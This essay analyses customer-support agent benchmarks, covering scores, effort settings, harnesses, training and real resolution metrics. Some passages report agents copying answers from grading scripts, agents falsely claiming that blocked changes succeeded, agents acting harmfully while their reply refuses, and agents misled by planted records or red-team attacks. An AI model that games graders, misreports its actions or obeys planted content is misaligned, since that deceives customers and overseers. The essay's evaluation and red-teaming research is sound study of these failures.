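The highest pass rate on the 125 customer-support tasks in CRM-Agent-Bench was 68.0%. The eight models with the highest overall scores came from three companies, and each passed between 60.0% and 65.6% of these tasks. Strong models might reach similar scores because the tasks are difficult, or because some sensible ways of handling a request don't meet the requirements.

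Overly strict or faulty tasks can't fully explain the lower pass rates in customer support, because they should lower every model's score by about the same proportion. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 89.5% of the tasks outside customer support and 63.2% of those within it. This would fit if about 29% of the customer support tasks were impossible to pass and the rest were as easy as tasks elsewhere. GPT-4.1 Nano passed 73.7% of the other tasks, so it should then have passed about 52% of the customer support tasks. It passed only 32.0%, so many of them must be harder, at least for a weak model.

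The requirements may still account for some of the strong models' failures, because a passing reference run doesn't show that the grader accepts other good solutions. The failure totals that Banerjee and colleagues report don't show whether this happened, since they count skipped lookups together with missing refunds. All the models scored lower on tasks labeled hard than on tasks labeled easy, by 5 to 27 percentage points. But hard tasks may also have more requirements, so this gap doesn't show whether the failures came from the requirements or from the models' own mistakes.

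68% is not necessarily a ceiling either, because the models may have failed different tasks. The first step is to find which of the 125 tasks all sixteen models failed. Support staff could then read the runs on those tasks without seeing the verdicts and decide whether the customer got the right result. If they accepted many runs, Banerjee and colleagues would need to loosen the requirements. If they rejected nearly all of them, the low scores would mostly reflect what the models can't yet do.

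## How settings, training and newer models change the scores

Even with sound tasks and an accurate grader, a pass rate describes one model in one harness, at one setting and on one date. Surge AI has published four quite different CoreCraft scores for GPT-5.2 alone:

| Test | GPT-5.2's pass rate |
|---|---|
| 150 tasks, run in November and December 2025 | 61% |
| Held-out tasks from a training study | 24.8% |
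| February 2026 leaderboard, high reasoning effort | 29.7% |
| The same leaderboard, extra-high reasoning effort | 42.6% |

Most of the drop from 61% is probably due to different tasks. The last two scores come from the same benchmark, so the 13-point difference between them comes from the setting and some luck.

### More thinking before each step

The reasoning effort setting controls how much text a model writes to itself before it acts or answers. In February, Mehta and colleagues listed Claude Opus 4.6 as passing 22.1% of the tasks at the default setting, 26.2% at high effort and 30.8% at the maximum. If the leaderboard has 195 tasks, as the scores suggest, Claude passed 17 more tasks at the maximum than at the default. GPT-5.2 passed 25 more at extra-high effort than at high.

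The paper's table includes GPT-5.2 only at high effort, which is why the highest score in it is 30.8%. When Surge AI launched the benchmark, it reported that GPT-5.2 passed more than 40% of tasks at maximum effort, which fits the 42.6% on the later leaderboard. The best result in February was therefore about 43%. GPT-5.2 could evidently do many of the tasks it failed at high effort, so those failures are poor evidence that it lacked the necessary abilities.

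Malay and colleagues varied the effort of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in seven areas of EnterpriseOps-Gym:

| Area | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 1.1% | 6.5% | 16.3% |
| Human resources | 0.0% | 9.2% | 16.3% |
| IT services | 1.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Team workspaces | 4.0% | 25.0% | 32.0% |
| Calendar | 8.7% | 24.0% | 35.6% |
| File storage | 8.6% | 29.5% | 41.0% |
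| Email | 25.0% | 45.2% | 42.3% |

At low effort, this model looks unable to do customer service. At high effort, it passes about one task in six, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16.7%. But more thinking didn't help everywhere. Scores in IT services stopped improving at medium effort, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse in customer service at high effort (14.1%) than at medium (15.4%). Malay and colleagues conclude that more thinking can't make up for every missing ability, which seems right. The results also mean that a developer has to try several settings before blaming a low score on the model.

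### What the harness lets a model do

The choice of tools can matter even more than effort. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave the same two models the same tasks with five different sets of tools. Some agents got a catalogue of tools with fixed names and fields, like those in CoreCraft. Others got a shell, a text interface through which an agent can run almost any command or program. A third group could write short programs that could only call tools from the catalogue.

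The researchers used 174 tasks from TheAgentCompany, the simulated software firm, and 480 from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. These are the strict pass rates for four of the five arrangements:

| Tools | TheAgentCompany: Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents: Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue only | 24.1% | 25.3% | 24.2% | 23.3% |
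| Programs that call the catalogue | 29.9% | 24.1% | 22.3% | 20.6% |
| Shell only | 50.6% | 47.7% | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| Shell and catalogue | 50.0% | 47.7% | 29.8% | 29.6% |

In TheAgentCompany, the shell doubled Claude's pass rate and cut its estimated cost per task from $1.20 to $0.37. The benefit was largest in software engineering and smallest in corporate law, so it is unclear how much the shell would help in customer support.

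Part of the gap may arise because the catalogue is incomplete. TheAgentCompany has no tools of this kind, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60, which don't cover everything an agent can reach through a shell. The ability to write code can't explain the whole gap, because agents that wrote programs using the same catalogue did little better than agents that called its tools one by one. But about a third of those programs failed in TheAgentCompany, so this comparison is also imperfect.

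Agents also have more ways to cheat in a more powerful harness. During development, some agents with a shell copied answers from the grading scripts in TheAgentCompany's public repository. Others read the files describing their simulated coworkers instead of contacting them. Mak and colleagues blocked both shortcuts before the runs they report.

A company may have good reasons not to let a support agent run arbitrary commands near customer records. Mak and colleagues recommend giving the agent a shell only where the company can isolate what it runs. A benchmark with fixed tools can therefore fairly test an agent that will have only fixed tools, even if it understates what the model could do with a shell.

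A harness can also change the ranking, because it affects models differently. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that Nemotron-3 30B, a small model, did badly with only a shell because it kept calling tools that weren't available. Such calls ended 66% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Stronger models that could combine shell commands were sometimes better off without ready-made tools.

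Elaborate harnesses can also lower scores. In EnterpriseOps-Gym's customer-service tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better when it wrote a plan first. But when Malay and colleagues also split each plan into subtasks and gave each one to a separate agent, the pass rate fell from 27.4% to 16.2%, slightly lower than with no plan. They suspect that the steps depended too much on one another.

### How Surge AI trained a model on CoreCraft

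A developer can also change the model itself by training it on similar tasks. Mehta and colleagues did this with GLM 4.6, an open-weight model with 357 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned a higher reward more likely. They split CoreCraft's tasks at random into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing. For each training task, they went through these steps:

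1. Start 16 containers with the same records and let the model attempt the task once in each.
2. Have an LLM judge mark each final response against the task's rubric.
3. Reward each attempt with the share of checks it met.
4. Compare each reward with those of the other attempts at the same task.
5. Adjust the model so that the choices in better-than-average attempts become more likely and those in worse ones less likely.
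6. Use the adjusted model for the next attempts.

The comparison in step 4 gives the method its name, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In its standard form, the score that guides the adjustment for attempt *i* is

*A*ᵢ = ( *r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a rubric has ten checks, and four attempts meet 4, 6, 6 and 8 of them. The rewards are 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.4 for the worst attempt, +1.4 for the best and 0 for the other two. A limit on each adjustment, called clipping, keeps a few attempts from changing the model too abruptly.

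None of these four attempts would pass under strict grading, but the model still learns from them because they can earn partial credit. If only a full pass earned a reward, all four would get zero and the model would learn nothing from comparing them. This is a good reason to train with partial credit and still test strictly.

Mehta and colleagues went through the training tasks once, which makes about 16,000 attempts. They then tested the model on the 150 held-out tasks and on other benchmarks:

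| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, held-out tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, simple calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, parallel calls | 91.0% | 95.5% |

On the held-out tasks, GLM 4.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 (33.49%) and almost caught GPT-5.1 at high effort (36.86%).

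The held-out tasks used the same shop, tools and policy as the training tasks, so GLM 4.6 could learn, for instance, that the order search stops at ten results. It could also learn what kind of answer scores well on the rubrics. Mehta and colleagues compared runs from before and after training and found that the trained model ordered its steps better and handled dates more carefully, but also wrote more complete and better-structured replies. In one example, its email about a shipment included the order number, carrier, delivery window and next steps. These details made the email better and also gave it more of the facts a rubric might require.

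The gains on τ²-Bench's retail tasks and Toolathlon are stronger evidence that the model learned something general, because those benchmarks have different tools and don't use CoreCraft's rubrics. The retail result is less certain. Its gain of 7.4 points is only eight or nine of about 115 tasks, and Mehta and colleagues don't say how many times they ran the test. They ran Toolathlon three times, and the trained model scored 25.0%, 26.9% and 25.0%. It averaged 33.2 turns per task there, up from 27.9 before training, so some of the gain may come from taking more turns.

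Mehta and colleagues believe that CoreCraft's quality, diversity and realism explain the transfer. Their experiment shows that training on CoreCraft helped one model, GLM 4.6, but not which features of CoreCraft were responsible, because it had no comparison environment. The same amount of training in a cruder simulated shop, or on any tasks that require many tool calls, might have improved GLM 4.6's τ²-Bench score just as much. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this gap and list comparisons with simplified versions of CoreCraft as future work, along with longer training and other base models.

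### A small model trained on ThinkingBox

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, on 187 tasks outside ThinkingBox-Bench. Its pass rate on the benchmark rose from 51.70% to 60.78%, above GPT-6 Astra's 58.31%. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, rose from 5.65% to 13.33% after a cheaper kind of training.

Li and colleagues also used GRPO, but with a reward of one if every check passed and zero otherwise. The model could therefore learn only from tasks it sometimes passed and sometimes failed. If a model has a 2% chance of passing a task, all eight attempts in a group will fail about 85% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. They tested candidate tasks before training and kept those the model had an estimated 8% to 90% chance of passing.

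The gain varied widely between companies. It was 14.5 points for the bank's help desk but only 3.9 for the retailer, where the model had already done best. Li and colleagues don't say whether the training tasks came from the same five companies. Their main results for the trained models come only from ThinkingBox-Bench, so it is unclear whether the gain carries over to other support work. They also report the best version saved during training but don't say which tasks they used to choose it. If they used the benchmark itself, the 60.78% is a little too high.

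Training on fewer than 200 tasks raised a small Qwen model's score above GPT-6 Astra's on this benchmark, but this does not show that Qwen is more capable in general. Developers can move a model several places up a ranking of support agents by training it on support tasks.

### CoreCraft's scores from February to November

By late November 2026, Surge AI's leaderboard had 63 entries. All but four of the scores match a whole number of tasks passed out of 195, as most of the February scores did. Models from February also still have their old scores, so Surge AI has probably kept the same tasks, or at least hasn't rerun the old models on new ones.

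| Developer | February 2026 | Best in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27.2% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 80.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, 30.8% | Claude Fable 5.1, 77.4% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Plus, 11.3% | Qwen 4 Max, 68.7% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, 8.7% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 66.1% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2, 24.1% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, 58.5% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3, 3.6% | Mistral Large 4, 47.7% |
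| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, 42.6% | GPT-5.5, 51.3% |

The top score rose by about 50 points from the 30.8% in Mehta and colleagues' paper, or by 38 from GPT-5.2's 42.6%. The second comparison is fairer because it uses the best available result at each date. The leaderboard changes quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 was first on Surge AI's November 23 version, and the Gemini 4 models appeared within the next five days.

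Versions of a model with nearly the same name can score quite differently. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 41.5%, and an update labelled 1017 scored 58.5%.

Some newer models scored unexpectedly low. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 68.2%, nine points lower than Fable 5.1. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 43.6%, barely higher than GPT-5.2. Muse Glimmer 30B, a far smaller model from Meta, scored 51.8%. OpenAI led the ranking in February, but its best model is now 27th.

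Chance could account for much of the difference between the two Fable models. Their scores differ by 18 tasks, about two standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent, and a list of 63 entries will contain some differences that large by chance. But chance can't explain the gap of more than 30 points between OpenAI's newest models and the leaders.

### The τ-bench family since 2024

Scores on the older benchmarks rose similarly over a longer period. In 2024, an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of τ-bench's airline tasks. By August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the retail tasks, 91.9%, according to AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*. That is close to the limit of about 92% that researchers at Amazon had estimated for the original, faulty version of these tasks. The telecom tasks added in 2025 can no longer separate strong models, as LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude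 Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%.

Sierra, the company behind Yao and colleagues' benchmark, added harder tasks in March 2026 with τ³-Bench. In its new banking tasks, an agent has to search 698 internal documents, and some of the tools it needs appear only there. To resolve a disputed card payment, for example, it may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2 at high effort, passed about 25% of the banking tasks. Giving agents the exact documents they needed raised the best result only to 40%, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty.

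The best banking score has since doubled. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%, all above the 40% that models reached in March when given the right documents.

Sierra also released a version for spoken conversations. Text agents passed about 85% of comparable tasks if they reasoned before answering, and about 54% if they didn't. Voice agents passed 31% to 51% with clear audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. Many failed at the start because they misheard a name or an email address and couldn't confirm who was calling.

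A τ-bench score therefore means little without the domain. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page gives four scores for Kolibri-1, a model that the German company Aleph Alpha tested itself. It passed 94.7% of the telecom tasks, 76.7% of the airline tasks, 69.9% of the retail tasks and 38.1% of the banking tasks. Sites like these also mix results from different sources, and LLM Reference marks the harness behind some scores as "not recorded", so small differences on such lists are very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

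### Why OpenAI's models trail on CoreCraft

General progress surely accounts for much of the rise in scores, since pass rates also went up on EnterpriseOps-Gym and τ³-Bench, which simulate different companies and use different graders. But general ability can't explain how the models rank on CoreCraft. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tie for first place, with 53 points each, in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index v4.3, which combines many tests. On CoreCraft, GPT-6 Astra scores 42.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 77.4%.

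Surge AI ran OpenAI's recent models at the maximum effort setting, so low effort isn't the reason either. Extra thinking could conceivably hurt them. GPT-5.2, for example, made 11 needless tool calls after it already had its answer. Surge AI could check this by publishing the models' scores at lower settings.

Other benchmarks offer a better clue:

| Model | CoreCraft | ThinkingBox-Bench | CRM-Agent-Bench |
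|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.7% | 66.5% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 61.9% | 81.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 58.3% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.4% | 65.4% | not tested |

Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.4 by 32 points on CoreCraft and by one point on ThinkingBox-Bench. It leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 22 points on CoreCraft and by just over one point on CRM-Agent-Bench. OpenAI's models seem to have trouble with something specific to CoreCraft.

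One possible explanation is the way they write their answers. CoreCraft's judge reads the final response, while ThinkingBox mostly checks the records. A model that does the right work but reports it briefly could fail CoreCraft's rubrics for leaving out a detail. Small differences in how often models leave out details would be enough to produce a large gap in scores. For example, if two models do the work correctly on 75% of tasks and each rubric requires ten facts, a model that mentions each fact 99% of the time passes 68% of the tasks (0.75 × 0.99¹⁰), while one that mentions each fact 94% of the time passes only 40%. CoreCraft would also penalise a model that tends to ask before it acts, because each agent has a single turn and nobody answers its questions.

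I find this explanation plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. CoreCraft also requires more searching than the other two benchmarks, and OpenAI's models might be worse at that. The effort settings differ too, since Li and colleagues ran the hosted models at medium effort. And GPT-6 Astra also did worse than GPT-5.4 on ThinkingBox-Bench, so the style of its final answers can't be the only problem. The failed runs that Surge AI analysed in its launch post come from February's models. If Surge AI published runs by GPT-6.2 Astra, readers could see whether the agent got the facts wrong or just didn't mention them. An easier test would be to add an instruction to report every relevant finding and see how much the score rises.

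### Whether developers trained on similar tasks

Companies that score well may also have trained their models on tasks like CoreCraft's. Mehta and colleagues write that CoreCraft was developed for training frontier models as well as evaluating them. Surge AI advertises reinforcement-learning environments "off the shelf" on its *Frontier Data for Enterprise* page. Its job advertisement *RL Environments Architect* describes building such environments as part of the company's work and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as partners. According to AI Engineer's *Surge AI* profile, the company supplies training data and environments to AI developers, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI buy its datasets.

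Surge AI does business with companies it ranks, and it has a training version of the benchmark. None of these sources shows that any of those companies bought CoreCraft's training tasks, or identifies the environments each one uses. Epoch AI, which interviewed 18 people from AI companies and environment startups, describes the market as largely hidden. A developer could also build its own simulated shop instead of buying from Surge AI.

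A business relationship alone can't explain the ranking, because OpenAI is on the list of partners and does poorly. Different purchases or training priorities could explain it, but this is speculation. In the two published experiments, training on similar tasks added 9 and 11 points. Large developers can train for much longer, so the effect might be bigger for them, but nobody outside these companies knows by how much.

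If a developer had trained only for CoreCraft, its models should have improved much more there than on other benchmarks. Claude's results don't clearly fit this pattern. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, the score rose from 30.8% to 68.7% on CoreCraft and from 32.1% to 66.5% on ThinkingBox-Bench, which Microsoft published only in August. The similar gains may reflect a general improvement in support work, but Opus 4.6's score on ThinkingBox-Bench was surprisingly low, far below the 59.2% of the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Opus 4.6 scored low because of a problem specific to that test, the real improvement there was much smaller. No comparable results from ThinkingBox-Bench or CRM-Agent-Bench are available for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1, their developers' best models on CoreCraft.

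Training a model for support work in general is a fair way to raise its score. A model that learns from simulated shops to look up delivery dates and follow return policies has become better at the job. A high score is misleading only if the model has learned the quirks of one shop or one grader, and testing it on a new simulated company with a different grader would reveal that.

Scores can also rise because an agent has seen the test itself. In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* page because the agent's harness contained examples from the test. Surge AI's launch post discusses four CoreCraft tasks and their solutions, but memorising all four would be worth only about two points out of 100. If other tasks have leaked, the effect could be larger. Developers also have a growing incentive to do well on these tests, since Artificial Analysis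 (2026) gave τ³-Bench's banking tasks 14% of the weight in its June index. It added a workflow benchmark to a later version of the index, and that benchmark's test tasks are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, deliberately or by accident.

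## What the scores say about real support work

A benchmark score describes only the requests in that benchmark, and a real support desk receives a different mix.

### Hard tasks and routine requests

Benchmark builders look for hard, varied tasks because easy ones don't show which agents are better. ServiceNow dropped tasks that its trial models solved too easily. Mehta and colleagues prefer a simulated world with "diverse, challenging tasks" to one with "redundant or trivial tasks". CoreCraft includes some basic requests, such as checking an order's status, but the best models failed most of the test in February, so basic requests probably made up little of it.

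Customers in a real support queue often ask the same question. If a hundred ask where their parcel is, the support desk has to answer a hundred times, but a benchmark builder would write at most one such task.

Take an agent that correctly handles 30% of hard requests and 95% of routine ones. If *h* is the share of hard requests, then

overall rate = 0.30 × *h* + 0.95 × (1 − *h*)

| Mix of requests | From hard requests | From routine requests | Overall rate |
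|---|---|---|---|
| 80% hard, 20% routine | 24% | 19% | 43% |
| 20% hard, 80% routine | 6% | 76% | 82% |

The same agent looks poor on the first mix of requests and fairly good on the second. A benchmark made up of hard tasks measures only the 30% pass rate on hard requests, which isn't enough to predict the overall rate. With 20% hard requests, the overall rate would be 62% if the agent handled 70% of routine requests correctly, and 85% if it handled 99%.

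The agent's failure rate also depends on whether the company can recognize hard requests in advance. Out of 1,000 requests in the second mix, the agent fails 180, and 140 of those are hard. If the company sent every hard request to a person, the agent would fail 40 of the remaining 800, or 5%. If the company recognized only 80% of the hard requests and sent those to a person, the agent would fail 68 of the remaining 840, or about 8%.

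The mix of cases differs from company to company. In evidueMaker's forum thread *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), one experienced user estimates that more than half of the cases at busy software companies come from user errors or unread documentation. That's one person's impression of one kind of business. A shop with a good parcel-tracking page may get few easy support questions.

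### Agents in use in 2025

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They kept only the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Among the 60 systems whose builders reported how many steps they ran before a person intervened, 68% ran for at most ten steps and 47% for fewer than five.

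The interviews only partly support Ritchie and colleagues' view that companies set such limits because of what the models can't do. Teams mentioned complex problems and unpredictable planning, but also speed. A limit of ten steps can still let an agent finish a support request, since the average ThinkingBox task takes 4.4 actions at the retailer and 8.8 at the travel company.

The survey covers much more than customer support, and only 40% of the systems mainly served outside customers. Many respondents probably came from the researchers' own networks, and they were using models from 2025. The survey shows how cautious companies were then, but not how much of that caution is still needed with today's models.

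Pan and colleagues also found that 15 of the 20 interviewed teams used no benchmark set. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which some users get one version of an agent and others get another. If companies published A/B tests of several models alongside the models' benchmark scores, readers could see whether models with higher scores also did better with real customers.

Switching to a newer model may not always improve an agent. A few teams kept using old models because a newer one broke an agent they had carefully adjusted to the previous model.

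### What a company means by "resolved"

Companies that sell support agents usually advertise a resolution rate. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charges $0.99 each time its agent Fin resolves a conversation. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer helped or leaves without asking for more help.

If the guest in the quiet-room task says thanks, the conversation counts as a resolution under this definition, although a strict grader fails it because the field in the booking is still empty. The two measures can also disagree in the other direction:

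| What happens | Strict pass | Fin resolution |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives a wrong answer and the customer leaves | No | Yes |
| The agent reports a refund that never went through, and the customer thanks it | No | Yes |
| The agent correctly refuses a refund, and the customer asks for a person | Yes | No |
| The policy requires a person to take over, and the agent hands over the case | Yes | No |

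A resolution rate may therefore be higher or lower than a strict pass rate for the same conversations. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* reports an average resolution rate of 76% across 12,000 customers. At Anthropic, one of those customers, the rate is 58%. Neither rate measures how often the company's records were correct afterwards.

The rate also depends on which conversations Intercom leaves out. In *Update to Fin performance metrics*, Sher explains a change from mid-2026 using a hypothetical company with 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin is active in 750 of them, gets a chance to answer in 500 and resolves 250. The change raises the resolution rate from 33% (250 of 750) to 50% (250 of 500), although Fin's work is the same. The new rate is a reasonable way to judge Fin's answers, but a manager deciding how many people to employ needs the share of all conversations that Fin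 resolved, which is still 25%.

### Customers who come back

Intercom stops counting a conversation as resolved if the customer returns to it for more help. But as evidueMaker points out, someone who reads Fin's answer, gives up and phones three days later starts a new case that isn't linked to the old one. Fin's guide calls the share of conversations that customers reopen within 24 hours the best single indicator of quality, but it doesn't publish that share for Fin.

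Fin customers who checked its resolutions got very different results. In evidueMaker's thread, a participant whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month reports that a few audits typically turned up only a handful of wrongly counted resolutions. In most of these, the person seeking help hadn't followed Fin's advice or disliked a correct answer. In the forum post *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, another Fin customer reviewed 16 resolutions from 40 tickets and judged that Fin hadn't solved nine of them, which would lower the resolution rate from 40% to 17.5%. This customer objects in particular to Fin getting credit for tickets that an employee answered afterwards.

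These are two customers' own counts, so they can't establish a typical error rate. A company could measure its own error rate by matching resolved conversations with later phone calls and emails from the same customers. When an agent can issue refunds, the company should also check that the money was sent.

### How often people get it right

An AI agent's error rate means little to a company that doesn't know its staff's error rate. According to TBPN Digest's *Eoghan McCabe on Intercom's AI agent Fin* (2025), Intercom's chief executive said only 65% of the tickets people resolve stay resolved.

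This is weak evidence. McCabe sells a product that competes with those people, and the digest doesn't explain how the 65% was measured. A ticket can also reopen even when the employee did everything right, for instance because a second parcel went missing.

If the figure is roughly right, though, customers often have to come back after talking to a person, so it would be unfair to compare an agent with a support desk that never makes mistakes. For a better comparison, a company could take closed cases handled by both people and agents, remove the names, and have experienced staff check the records and replies by the same rules.

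### Companies that changed course

In early 2024, the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. According to the announcement, reprinted in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. The drop in repeat inquiries is the more useful figure, because a customer can be satisfied with an answer that turns out to be wrong.

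Two years later, Klarna's chief executive said that a growing share of its staff would be supporting customers (Mukherjee, *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) lists Klarna among companies that are rehiring because AI fell short of their expectations.

Both accounts could be true, so the rehiring doesn't prove that the agent failed. An agent can handle most routine chats well even if the company had cut too many of the people needed for the rest. Klarna's chief executive explained the change by the value of human relationships, which no benchmark here measures. We also can't tell from the rehiring how often the agent made mistakes.

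From January 1, 2027, California businesses must try to connect chatbot customers with a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Under this rule, an agent that hands over a case promptly and with the right information is doing part of its job, even though its resolution rate goes down.

### What a mistake costs

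Whether an 80% success rate is good enough depends mostly on what happens in the other 20% of cases. Let *p* be the agent's success rate and *r* the cost of having an employee review one result. The employee notices a share *d* of the mistakes and fixes each for *f*, while a mistake that nobody notices costs *L*. The average cost per request is then

*r* + (1 − *p*) × [ *d* × *f* + (1 − *d*) × *L* ]

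Suppose a review costs $0.50, the employee notices 90% of the mistakes, and each repair costs $2. For 1,000 requests and an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the totals are:

| Cost of an unnoticed mistake | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| $50, such as a refund to the wrong person | $10,000 | $1,860 |
| $3, such as a ticket in the wrong queue | $600 | $920 |

Under these assumptions, review saves money if an unnoticed mistake costs more than about $4.80. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, the threshold rises to about $13.

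The result depends heavily on how many mistakes the employee notices. If the employee notices only half, the total with review in the first row is $5,700. Mistakes can be hard to notice, since most failed attempts in ThinkingBox ended with a normal closing message.

L'Oréal's advisers use an AI tool but stay in charge of the work. According to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), sending a discount code used to take an adviser ten minutes and about 15 screens, and now the adviser types a request to the tool. The company measured a 64% cut in case handling time. An attentive adviser can correct a wrong code before the customer sees it, so a tool with a mediocre pass rate could still save time, as long as checking its work is faster than doing it by hand.

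Intercom also reports that some businesses using Fin have rules that require a person to work alongside it. Asking the customer to confirm a change before the agent makes it costs less than employing a reviewer. This helps when the agent has picked the wrong order or date, but not when the customer wants something the policy forbids, because the customer will confirm it.

Companies can also limit what the agent can do. Pan and colleagues describe agents that can only read records, agents with the same access rights as the employee they assist, and agents that need a person's approval for critical steps. They found the tightest limits on systems that serve outside customers. Capping each refund at $50 makes a $5,000 mistake much less likely, whatever the agent's pass rate, though the company would also need to limit how often the agent can issue refunds.

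Limiting an agent's permissions can protect records but lead to a different kind of mistake, in which the agent claims to have made a change that was blocked. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, let agents attempt changes in a simulated company but blocked every one. In most tasks, the agent got an error message saying that nothing had changed. Agents still often told the customer or a colleague that they had made the change. False claims about actions or records were the most common violation, occurring in 290 of 2,304 runs.

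### Hostile customers and misleading records

The simulated customer in ThinkingBox always cooperates, so a high score can't show what an agent does when a customer lies, applies pressure or tries to trick it.

Sadon and colleagues tested 19 models on 41 tasks that covered some of these situations. In some tasks, a customer pressed for a refund that the contract didn't allow. In others, the researchers planted false information in the company's tickets, chats or documents. They also included requests that looked suspicious but were legitimate, so that an agent couldn't do well by refusing everything.

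Agents committed a violation in 40% of the runs that produced an answer. The four best models did so in 22% to 24%. These figures don't predict how often an agent would misbehave on an ordinary day, because the researchers built every task around something that could lead it astray. They do show that good results on normal requests are no guarantee:

| Model | CoreCraft pass rate | Runs with a violation in the Era by Eon test |
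|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.4% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.7% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | More than 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 22% |

GPT-6 Astra has the lowest CoreCraft score of these four models and also the fewest violations. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the effort settings differed between the tests. But a company that chooses an agent by its CoreCraft score alone could get one that is easier to mislead.

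The overall violation rate also averages over large differences between types of task. Claude Opus 5.5 committed violations in 3 of 36 runs with confidential fields and planted documents, but in 12 of 18 runs on refunds and orders. GPT-6 Astra committed them in 12 of 36 and 0 of 18, respectively. A model can also have a low rate because it does little. Nova Pro was among the four best models at avoiding violations but completed only 30 of its 122 answered runs correctly, compared with 88 of 123 for GPT-6 Astra.

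*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied more determined attackers. The platform is for red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system do harm, and covers 14 areas, including customer service. An automated attacker searched for methods that worked, and people reviewed the results. Every agent tested could be misled, and even the most robust one failed against about a quarter of the attacks. Most customers never try anything like this, so the rate is a better guide to what a skilled attacker could achieve than to how many attacks a company should expect.

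Some agents carried out a harmful action and then refused in their reply, so a grader that reads only the reply would count it as a proper refusal. Chen and colleagues also found that warnings in an agent's instructions reduced the success of attacks but weren't enough, and they recommend controls outside the model. For example, a spending limit in the refund tool works even when an attacker has convinced the agent.

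### Policies that change

The rules in a benchmark are fixed, but real companies change theirs and don't always update every document at once. Suppose CoreCraft extended its return window from 21 to 30 days. An old help article might still list 21 days, and the new rule might apply only to orders placed after a certain date. An agent that passed every return task in the benchmark could still give customers the wrong deadline after the change.

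Teaching agents to adapt quickly isn't enough, because false information can look like a genuine update. Sadon and colleagues included two tasks about a confidential score that rates how likely a customer is to leave. In one, a chat message and a note on the ticket remind staff to keep the score internal. In the other, the message and note say the company now shares the score with customers, so the correct reply includes it. But in a third task, planted chat messages falsely said that a solved ticket had been reopened, and agents repeated the claim in 47 of 57 runs. Agents must work out which sources have the authority to change a rule or a record. Companies can make this easier by keeping current policies in one place that only authorized staff can edit.

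### Rare but expensive errors

A small benchmark is likely to miss an error that happens once in 1,000 requests. If CoreCraft's leaderboard has 195 tasks, as its scores suggest, an agent with this error rate would complete the whole set without making the error about 82% of the time. Making it once would lower the score by half a percentage point, the same as leaving out a required bullet list.

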